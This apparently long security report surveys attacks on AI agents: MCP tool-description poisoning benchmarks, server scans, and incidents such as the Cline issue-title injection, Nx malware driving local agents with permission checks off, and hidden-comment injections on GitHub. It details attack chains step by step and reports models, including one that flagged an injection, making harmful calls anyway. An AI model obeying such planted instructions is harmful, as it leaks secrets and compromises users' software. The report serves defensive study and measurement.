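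| The planted secret arrived there | 255 | 2.8% |

The 2.8% figure underestimates real harm. In 1,067 of the weakest cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, but the test version only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in it. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and report that their readings converged on the automatic verdicts. A second full run changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

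The rate varied widely between models: 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did better than its older ones, the reverse of the MCPTox pattern, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7% against 21.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks, but in four of them it called the description a prompt injection before making the harmful call anyway.

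The scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models' training may have included similar attacks. A rate near zero on this test is therefore only weak evidence that a model would resist an attack written specifically for it.

No framework inspected tool descriptions for instructions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and most of the exceptions had accidental causes. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it seldom completed the outgoing calls. Still, the software had some influence that the averages do not show. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups, so Huang and colleagues' claim that the client matters is right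 for some models.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. The maintainers of the MCP software kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. Microsoft, replying about a related framework, said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is defensible for a single component, but together they leave only the model and the user to catch a poisoned description.

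### Why the results disagree

Attack success rates against DeepSeek-R1 varied so much between tests that a single rate means little. Attacks succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark with 32 cases that ran eight models through Cline, attacks that aimed to execute commands succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 98% of the time.

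| Study | Models | Servers and tools | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Seven clients, mostly on Claude | One malicious server, four poisoned tools | Attack completed undetected | 0 to 4 of 4 attacks per client |
| Wang and colleagues (MCPTox) | 20 settings | 45 servers, 353 tools | Model proposed the harmful call to a legitimate tool | 36.5% on average |
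| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 | One legitimate server with five tools, one malicious server | Agent made a harmful call or contacted the attacker's address | 22.9% overall |

Part of the spread in success rates comes from how the attacks are worded, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. MCPTox took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, which plants them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. Their success rate fell to 0.1% or less on the model tested. The paper suggests that the instructions may have failed because they never told the model when to act.

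The studies also treat approval differently. In the test of Cursor, a person approved the tool call that exposed the files. MCPTox evaluates only the call the model proposes, before anyone could approve it. Shaikh and Montaruli's software ran the agents automatically. None of these rates measures how often a real user would notice a malicious call and refuse it.

The results for Cline are another hint that the model matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues rank Cline as one of the two safest clients, yet in *When the Manual Lies*, Claude 4 Sonnet followed 96% of the command-execution attacks through it. The two studies may have used different versions of Cline and different attacks, but Cline's own checks can't have stopped many attacks in those runs. The models also completed the user's request at least 97% of the time in that category, so the user would have had little reason to suspect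 anything.

The success rate can also depend on the unit counted. *MCPShield* (2026) defines it as the share of malicious servers that cause harm. If one server tries ten attacks and one works, the rate is 10% per attack and 100% per server. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) counts any call to the malicious tool as a success. In one of its attacks, which only required the tool to be present, the average success rate fell from 100% for older models to 94% for newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In another, which relied on how the description presented the tool, it fell from 35% to 17%.

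MCPTox and the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli give the agent only a single request, so they miss servers that behave well at first and turn malicious later. The benchmarks MSB and MCP-SafetyBench combine real servers with longer interactions, according to a comparison in *TrustShiftProbe* (2026). *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that MCP-SafetyBench covers 20 types of attack. These two benchmarks suit developers who want to test for more than poisoned tool descriptions.

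### Scans of published servers

Hasan and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the first large scans. They examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 343 official and 1,556 from the community, according to *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026). They used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and a scanner made for MCP. Huang and colleagues' journal version reports that 7.2% of the servers (about 137) had conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5% (about 104) showed signs of tool poisoning. The journal summary doesn't say how many of these detections anyone confirmed by hand, which matters a lot for the tool-poisoning figure.

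*Exposed by Design* (2026) contacted servers running on the internet. Of those it audited, 91.8% had no OAuth layer. The scan also found 687 instances of tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls.

A separate survey of 7,973 remote servers, which Shaikh and Montaruli cite, found that 40.55% had no authentication at all. This doesn't contradict the 91.8% figure, because a server that requires an API key has authentication without OAuth, and the two surveys covered different servers.

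*Exposed by Design* describes VIPER-MCP, which analysed 39,884 GitHub repositories by tracing how outside input flows through the code, and used a language model to help generate exploits. A working exploit is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a suspicious line of code. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar and Misra, 2026) used static analysis to match weaknesses in open-source servers to known attack patterns, and concluded that many servers contain exploitable weaknesses. Static analysis can point to such a weakness, but whether an attacker can reach it may depend on how the owner runs the server.

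### How false alarms inflate an estimate

Conventional bugs are fairly common, so a scanner that raises some false alarms still gives a usable estimate of how many there are. Poisoned tool descriptions are probably rare, so false alarms can outnumber real cases.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It detected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public servers. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use it instead.

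Suppose this scanner checks 10,000 tool descriptions, 1% of which are poisoned. We assume it has a 44.4% chance of catching each poisoned description, although the researchers measured that rate per scenario.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned descriptions | 100 | 44 |
| Harmless descriptions | 9,900 | 713 |
| Total | 10,000 | 757 |

The scan would flag 7.6% of descriptions as poisoned when only 1% are, and about 94% of the flags would be wrong. If no descriptions were poisoned, the scanner would still flag 7.2%.

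If p is the true share, s is the share of real cases the scanner catches, and f is its false-positive rate, the flagged share is p × s + (1 − p) × f. When p is small, the flagged share is mostly f. If s and f are known, a researcher can calculate p as (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The error rates below show how uncertain a figure like 5.5% is, but they are only illustrative because Hasan and colleagues used a different scanner. If a scanner catches 44.4% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless servers, then 5.5% flagged means a true share of about 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the reported figure. If it wrongly flags only 1%, the true share is about 10.4%, nearly double the reported figure.

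Counting servers instead of descriptions raises the false-positive rate, because one flagged tool is enough to flag its server. The servers in MCPTox had about eight tools each. With a 7.2% false-positive rate per description, a harmless server of that size would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The real chance is probably lower, since descriptions that mention other tools tend to come from the same servers.

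Reading every flagged description would remove the false alarms. In the example, this would leave the 44 real cases but still miss the other 56. The researcher would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged descriptions to estimate how many real cases the scanner missed.

### Flaws in servers that nobody uses

Scans usually count a weekend project the same as a server with thousands of users, and many servers soon disappear. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of confirmed servers were gone when the researchers measured again about 72 hours later. The share of servers with a flaw therefore doesn't measure the share of users at risk. A flaw in one popular server could affect more people than the same flaw in a hundred abandoned ones.

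A bug in a repository server that nobody has installed endangers nobody yet, and a poisoned description in it reaches no model. The flaw still matters to anyone who later installs the server or copies its code. If the same author also wrote a popular server, the flaw may point to the same mistake there, though a scan of abandoned code can't establish that.

An MCP server on the internet can be dangerous even if nobody uses it. If it offers a shell tool and has no access controls, an attacker can connect directly and run commands on its machine, without needing an agent or injected text. The owner may have forgotten about the server, but the machine can still hold credentials or provide a way into a private network.

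## Real compromises involving agents and their tools

In most of the incidents below, the attacker got in through a conventional flaw or an overly powerful credential, and an AI agent was involved only later or not at all. The main exception is the compromise of Cline, the coding agent that appeared in several of the tests above. In that case, the attacker probably got in through an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue.

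### From an issue title to Cline's release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code Action answered new issues. As Rizwan explains in *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's account of the incident, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt.

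Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness later that month. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes a path with four steps:

1. The attacker writes a title that presents the installation of a package as something the agent needs for its work. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the runner.
2. That code replaces downloaded components in the repository's build cache.
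3. The nightly release workflow, which publishes a test version of Cline, loads the replaced files and so runs the attacker's code.
4. The code reads the credentials that this workflow uses to publish Cline on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and on two marketplaces for code-editor extensions.

Cline had restricted the triage agent's repository token to reading code and writing to issues, and the workflow held no release credentials. These limits didn't cover the cache, which every workflow on the default branch could write to. Willison (2026) points out that the triage and release workflows also cached their components under the same name. The release workflow loaded whatever was stored under that name without checking which workflow had written it.

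A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when a repository's cache grows too large. GitHub did this once a day until November 2025, when it began deleting them immediately. According to Khan, this change made it practical to replace entries within a single run.

The credentials for the nightly version could also publish the production version, because both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the two versions shared one package.

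### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of Cline's repository and with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. Khan worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique in other projects. Rizwan also writes that an attacker "could" use the cache route, but doesn't state that the thief did.

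Most of the evidence about the real attacker comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, using a security tool built on Claude Code. He found that on 28 January an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened an issue in Cline's real repository. The title closely resembled those Khan had used in his tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title.

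| Step | What Khan demonstrated | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Title makes the agent run outside code | Worked in every attempt on a copy | The issue of 28 January, but no published log of the agent's response |
| Poisoned cache reaches the release workflow | Not tested on Cline | Failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, with a trace typical of Khan's own public cache-poisoning tool |
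| Release credentials leave the runner | Not tested on Cline | An anonymous email on 10 February claiming to have them |
| Attacker publishes a release | Not tested | Version 2.3.0 on npm, 17 February |

The attacker most likely got in through the injected title, given the timing and the copied wording. Khan calls this the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the person who poisoned the cache used it.

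It is less certain who published the package. Bargury attributes the whole attack to that one account with "high confidence" and believes its owner was hunting for bug bounties, partly because the account had attacked a New Relic test repository the day before. But his working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether a third person obtained the stolen tokens and published the package.

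The attack also began 12 days before Khan made the flaw public, so the attacker can't have got the idea from his article. It probably came from his tests, which he had run in a public copy of the repository, where anyone could read his trial issues from 2 January.

### A failed repair and an unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number that looked automatically generated. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials.

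Cline replaced the two marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan writes that the team saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but that the page didn't list the exposed one. When the anonymous email arrived the next day, Khan forwarded its claims to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that all earlier tokens had stopped working.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was identical to the previous one except for an added installation script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token.

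Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on 9 February, and by 17 February the attacker needed only a token that somebody had taken earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the attack as somebody exploiting the same flaw eight days after its disclosure.

The package had about 4,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity quoted in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may be lower. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

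Rizwan reports no theft of user data and considers OpenClaw harmless. GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity, which Bargury disputes because the attacker could publish official releases of Cline. The actual harm was small, although "harmless" understates the risk of an agent that can run commands and is installed without the machine owner's knowledge. But the access was serious, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

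Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installs, was not compromised. Cline compared every release since 21 December with its build records and found no unauthorised version. But if the thief also had the marketplace tokens, as the anonymous email claimed for one of them, the thief may have been able to publish a malicious update to those users for several days before 9 February.

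Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle release credentials. It also replaced the permanent npm token with OpenID Connect (OIDC), so each release run now proves its identity to get a short-lived credential. After replacing a credential, the team now tests whether the old one still works.

Khan had recommended removing the triage agent's shell and write tools, keeping caches out of release workflows and using a separate publisher for nightly versions. Removing the shell would have stopped the attack at the first step, and removing the cache would have stopped it at the third. Cline told him that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval. That protects the official release process, but anyone with the npm token can publish outside it.

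### The same cache route without an agent

The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, used a poisoned cache and did not involve an AI agent. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes how an outsider's pull request ran under `pull_request_target` and wrote to the default branch's cache. The release workflow then loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker published 84 versions across 42 packages.

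TanStack's release process already used short-lived credentials, and the attacker took one from the runner's memory while it was valid. The malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built them. Keeping caches out of the release workflow would have stopped this attack, but switching to OIDC, as Cline did, would not have been enough by itself.

GitHub closed this direct route about six weeks after the TanStack attack by restricting cache writes, as described in the first section. The agent's contribution at Cline was a shell that let a stranger run code, which at TanStack was possible because a workflow ran the stranger's pull request.

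### An automated attacker using conventional flaws

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in well-known open-source projects. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies its software as OpenClaw. The attacker used an agent to carry out this campaign, but most of the targets had no agent to hijack.

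*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes seven targets. In three, a workflow ran an outsider's code with the project's access. In three more, the attacker put commands in the name of a branch or file, and the workflow passed that name to a shell. Both are conventional flaws that a scanner can find in a workflow file.

Sharma's summaries variously give four, five and six successful attacks. The totals differ because he confirms code execution in only three projects, infers it in two others from unusual pauses in the logs, and reports a partial success in one more. One of the inferred cases is a Datadog repository, where maintainers added fixes within nine hours. Datadog says the campaign validated its existing controls.

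The remaining target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. This was configuration-file injection against a live project, a few months before GitInject measured this type of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the instructions in two pull requests and warned the maintainers in its reviews.

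Sharma credits Claude's refusal as the only defence that held in the campaign, but he also reports that the workflow barred the agent from writing files or running Git operations. Those limits would have prevented the first two actions even if Claude had complied. But they allowed the agent to post comments, so the refusal prevented a false approval. Two refusals of fairly blatant instructions are weak evidence of how well refusal would work against subtler attacks.

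Sharma writes that every attack in the campaign depended on an unexpected outgoing connection from a runner. His employer, StepSecurity, sells a tool that blocks such connections. His claim fits the attacks that downloaded code, but a false approval on GitHub wouldn't have needed such a connection.

### Trivy's two compromises

The campaign did the most damage to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security that many projects run in their CI pipelines. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw used a pull request from outside the project to steal a powerful access token. Nineteen minutes later, somebody used the token to change the repository directly. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published an altered version of Trivy's editor extension.

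The order of events is not fully clear. Robert, a technical blogger, gives a timeline from a Trivy maintainer's audit log in which the stolen token was in use before hackerbot-claw, the account known for the theft, opened its pull request. BoostSecurity links an earlier throwaway account to the campaign, so the token may have been stolen before hackerbot-claw appeared.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company replaced credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* says at least 33 workflows across Aqua's organisation used the exposed token, which helps explain why it was hard to replace.

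On 19 March, an attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Projects that used one of those labels ran the new code without any change to their own workflows. The code collected credentials from the runner, then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed.

Users were exposed for about three to twelve hours, depending on the component. Aqua Security tells them to assume that every secret an affected run could reach was stolen. That is the right precaution, but it doesn't establish how many secrets the attacker took. The attacker didn't need to hijack an agent. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) classifies the Trivy releases separately from hackerbot-claw's attacks because the later attacker used compromised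 credentials.

### Malware that uses the victim's own agent

The altered Trivy extension prompted AI agents on developers' machines to collect information and upload it. Robert puts the exposure at about 34 hours and reports that nobody has found a public repository like the one the extension was designed to create. That suggests this part of the attack failed, though an attacker could have deleted a repository before anyone saw it.

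Attackers had used local agents in this way before. On 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, and these remained on npm for four hours. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the break-in began with a pull request whose title contained shell commands. A workflow passed the title to a shell, which let the attackers obtain a repository token with write access. They used this token to start the release workflow with an altered script and steal the npm token.

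The Nx attack was ordinary command injection, and no AI agent read the pull request title. Passing the title through an environment variable, as Google's Gemini workflow did, would have stopped it. The Nx maintainers had removed the flawed workflow from their default branch the day before the theft. But at the time, GitHub used the version of such a workflow on the branch the pull request targeted, and GitHub Security Lab found that other branches still contained the vulnerable version.

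After a developer installed a malicious package, the malware looked for agents such as Claude and Gemini and, according to Snyk, started them with their permission checks turned off. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* reports that the malware prompted them for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and configuration files containing secrets.

The malware was already running as the user and could start the agent itself, so the attacker didn't need indirect prompt injection, which tricks an agent through text it reads during a task. The malware also extracted GitHub and npm credentials directly, without using an agent, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* suggests that attackers may have used agents because security software trusts them or doesn't recognise a plain-language request as malware.

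The Nx malware uploaded what it found to public repositories. GitHub took those repositories offline, but in a second wave an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Nx now requires approval for every outside contributor's workflow run and a second authentication step for each release.

A month before the Nx attack, an attacker altered Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with too many permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the automated release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

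The attacker's code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, but a syntax error prevented this and protected customers. AWS found no changes to their systems. The release process had no effective check on who had added the code.

### Attacks on exposed MCP servers

Attackers also target MCP servers directly. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts and records attacks. Attackers exploited its internet-facing MCP servers to run commands, and sent prompt injections to agent frameworks without knowing whether an agent would read them.

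Wiz's decoys confirm that people exploit open MCP servers in practice, which the earlier scans could not establish. But a decoy has no users to harm and can't show how many real organisations have suffered losses.

### What victims detected and disclosed

These reports trace an attack from its entry point to its effect on users, which no benchmark does, but they depend on someone noticing the attack. Nx's team realised that the malicious packages came from outside its release process because they lacked provenance. TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance, so they didn't show that warning sign. According to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log also didn't record the poisoned cache entry.

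Attackers also remove evidence. The Nx attacker deleted branches and workflow runs. The issue that probably started the Cline compromise has disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered its text only because GH Archive had a copy, and he couldn't recover the files it led to. An issue in a private repository would have had no public copy, so published incidents probably underrepresent companies' internal projects. They also overrepresent conspicuous attacks, since someone who made an agent reveal one key and then used it quietly might never appear in an incident report.

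Victims' first statements can be wrong or incomplete. AWS announced on 23 July that somebody had "attempted" a change and that no end users were affected. Two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had reached customers in a release. Cline said it had revoked every token, but six days later somebody used one. Both companies published the corrections themselves, and Cline's final account is unusually detailed, but outsiders can't check the private logs behind such accounts.

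### The incidents compared

| Incident | Entry point | Agent's part | Authority abused | Confirmed harm | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Overly powerful GitHub token | Intended target of the added code | Write access to the extension's repository | Malicious code shipped but failed to run | A token without write access |
| Nx, August 2025 | Shell commands in a pull request title | Malware used local agents to search for secrets | Repository token, then npm token | Theft and public exposure of developers' secrets | Treating the title as data; a read-only token |
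| Cline, January–February 2026 | Probably an injected issue title | Probably ran the attacker's code | Shared cache, then npm token | Unwanted agent in a package with about 4,000 downloads | No shell for the triage agent; no cache in the release workflow |
| ambient-code, February 2026 | Replaced CLAUDE.md in a pull request | Refused the instructions | None | None | Refusal and tool limits did stop it; loading guidance only from the project's own branch would have removed the route |
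| Trivy, February–March 2026 | Conventional workflow flaw | Attacker's tool; later, local agents targeted through an extension | Access token that still worked after the first repair | Deleted releases; malware that collected credentials | No outsiders' code in jobs with secrets; complete credential replacement |
| TanStack, spring 2026 | Outsider's pull request wrote to the cache | None | Short-lived release credential | 84 malicious package versions | Read-only cache for outsiders' runs |

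## How many workflows are exposed and how many attacks are attempted

Two studies from 2026 separately counted the workflows that a stranger could hijack and the attacks that strangers attempt, neither of which can be measured from published incidents. In May, Wang and colleagues judged 496 of 13,392 AI-assisted workflows on GitHub exploitable. In November, Nakibly and Babo reported 43 attacks on agents among about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. The weakness looks fairly common, even though attacks look very rare.

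### Agentic Workflow Injection

Wang and colleagues looked for a flaw they call Agentic Workflow Injection, in which an outsider's text reaches a model's prompt and can then change what the workflow does with the project's authority. The term covers the two patterns from the first section: prompt-to-agent, which works through an agent's tools, and prompt-to-script, which works through a script that acts on the model's answer.

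The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository contains both patterns. Its maintainers also overrode the Codex action's default check, so any GitHub user can trigger the labeller, which would be of little use to a public project if it ignored strangers' issues.

To find such workflows, the researchers built TaintAWI. It uses taint analysis, which marks the data an attacker controls as "tainted" and follows it through a program without running the program. On the issue labeller, the analysis goes like this:

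1. TaintAWI marks the issue's title and body as tainted, because anyone can write them.
2. It follows them into the prompt of the Codex action. That action runs an agent with tools, so this is a prompt-to-agent path.
3. It marks the agent's answer as tainted too. No code copies the issue into the answer, but TaintAWI assumes that whoever influences the prompt can influence the answer.
4. It follows the answer out of the first job and into the script that changes labels, which makes a prompt-to-script path.
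5. It checks whether anything prevents an outsider from starting the run, such as a list of permitted users. The labeller permits everybody, so TaintAWI reports it.

A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as protection in step 5, because the model reads it alongside the attack.

Step 3 accounts for most of TaintAWI's detections. Without it, TaintAWI detects only 103 of the 496 exploitable workflows. Four other scanners each detected between 66 and 78. The comparison favors TaintAWI, since the 496 are its own confirmed reports and the other scanners had no rules for following a model's answer.

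TaintAWI also misses some exploitable workflows. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 exploitable workflows among them. If that rate held for all of those scanners' remaining alerts, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 workflows, or fewer if the scanners raised some of the same alerts. Nobody knows how many exploitable workflows all five tools missed.

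### What "exploitable" means

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, judged 496 "exploitable under our threat model" and rejected the other 23 as false alarms. Their threat model, which this report also uses, is an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account.

A workflow is exploitable in this sense if such a person can start it, their text reaches a model, and the model or a later script can act on the result. Wang and colleagues don't report attacking the workflows, and their definition doesn't require the model to obey that text. They also acknowledge that a project's policies, missing secrets or a broken workflow could stop an attack that looks possible. Six of the nine models in GitInject's live tests refused every attack in the text of a pull request or issue. The number of workflows that an attacker could take over is therefore unknown, and probably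 lower than 496.

The possible damage varies too. In 391 of the 496 cases, the workflow can change something on GitHub, though this may be only a label or a comment. In 307, it can run a shell command or another tool.

Most of the 496 workflows don't contain an agent in this report's sense. In 393 of them, the AI component is GitHub's `ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer but gives the model no tools. All of these are prompt-to-script cases. In the other 103, or 0.8% of the workflows studied, a stranger's text can steer an agent that has tools. That is a better figure for the risk of hijacked agents than the 3.7% that all 496 represent.

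### Default settings

The share of exploitable workflows varies greatly between components. For each component, the table shows the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of workflows in the study that use it.

| Component | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
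| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Of the ten most widely used components, only `codex-action` and `claude-code-action` have a built-in check on who started the run. Anthropic's base component has no such check, and its share is about 35 times that of the company's main component. Of the 1,033 AI components the researchers examined, 21 had such a check.

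Maintainers seldom make up for a missing check. TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a sensitive step if nothing blocked the run. A check in the component protected 335 of these, and a check the maintainer added to the workflow protected 56, with 29 counted in both groups. This is the best evidence so far that a vendor's default protects more workflows than advice to customers does, an argument raised by the disputes over GitLost and Claude Code Security Review. The evidence is observational, though, and people may choose `ai-inference` for jobs that need to answer strangers, such as summarising new issues.

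The figure for `claude-code-action` is probably somewhat too low. TaintAWI follows text that a workflow copies into a prompt, but an agent can also fetch an issue with its own tools, which is how Aikido obtained a token after switching off the component's check. TaintAWI's listed sources also omit guidance files such as CLAUDE.md, which GitInject's most successful attacks used.

This gap weakens one of the paper's recommendations. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to give the agent only the issue's number and let it retrieve the text through a restricted command. This keeps the issue text out of the maintainer's prompt, but the agent still reads it as a tool result. A scanner that looks for issue text in prompts would not flag this workflow.

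### Copied templates

Many maintainers start from an official example and copy its mistakes. GitHub's collection of starter workflows included one that used a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. It pasted the summary directly into a shell command, so the shell could treat part of it as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the correction didn't reach existing copies, which accounted for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports.

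In Google's official example for `run-gemini-cli`, the agent received a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers with labels for each. A script checked that the labels were permitted, but didn't check that each number belonged to the batch. An attacker who planted instructions in one issue could therefore change the labels on a different issue or a pull request. A script that limits an agent to approved labels must also restrict which issues it can apply them to.

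Google changed the example after the researchers reported it. The researchers write that more than 100 workflows had adopted it or a close variant. Only 31 confirmed cases use Google's component, so most of those copies either had some protection or were missed by the scanner.

### What happened to the reports

Of the 496 cases, 153 were already reported but unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown cases because their repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or at least one recorded successful workflow run. The repositories for the remaining 156 had neither, so some may be experiments that nobody runs.

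Of the 187 cases, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for vulnerability reports, so the researchers asked the maintainers to open one and withheld the technical details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies. Maintainers had fixed 21 of those cases and accepted three more, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged one each.

One of the fixed workflows belonged to OWASP, the non-profit whose security advice for GitHub Actions appeared earlier in this report. In 24 of 26 replies, maintainers accepted the problem, which suggests that they found the reports credible. But maintainers who disagreed may not have answered, so the replies don't confirm the 95.6% precision that the researchers calculate from their own review.

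### A census of hidden text

To find out how often attackers target exposed workflows, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items dating back to August 2025 from GH Archive, which also contains comments.

They searched only for text that GitHub hides from human readers, which in these items meant HTML comments. In a one-month trial, searching for suspicious phrases had produced 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording, vulnerability reports and tests of security filters.

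About 4.9 million items contained hidden text after the researchers removed routine markers left by other software. Two language models, run one after the other, reduced these to 13,141. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own form for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into each one. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 individually and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items.

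| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A notice telling agents to leave the human's section alone |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A false notice that an issue has passed a security check |

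Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text intended to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They exclude people testing agents in their own repositories, and clearly marked tests that can't do harm. If a text asks an agent to run commands, they don't exclude it based on an unsupported claim that it is a test.

The manual review mattered most for the attacks. The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found another 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as attempts to steer an agent's writing, for a total of 43. Publishing the model's labels unchecked would have inflated the number of attacks almost 24 times. Scans for poisoned MCP tools may be prone to the same kind of error. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, but the paper doesn't report how often the two reviews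 agreed.

### Who the attackers targeted

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at obtaining the agent's secrets, 16 at using the agent for an unrelated task, and 8 at dictating its verdict on an issue or pull request.

Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, which in 17 cases was a triage agent. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine attacks, all in Google and Microsoft repositories, named the agent's actual tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the workflow's definition, so the attackers had read it first. Reading it takes little effort because the files are public, but it shows that the attackers had chosen their targets.

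In one of Microsoft's repositories, an ordinary-looking bug report contained a hidden note to the triage classifier, which was meant to keep untrusted issues away from later steps. The note said the issue had already passed review and instructed the classifier to return the values that would let it through. An attack like this needs no access to secrets or a shell, as long as the workflow relies on the classifier's verdict.

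In a much smaller case, a game bot on the chat service Discord turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner had a coding agent implement. One user asked for a new command and added that it should secretly award them a million points. The agent would have built this backdoor into the game only if it had treated the request as a specification.

One account inflated the total by posting the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories on one day. Any agent that took on the work was supposed to promote the account's projects first. Without these issues, 32 attacks remain, or about one in 4.5 million items, and the six companies' share rises from 44% to 59%.

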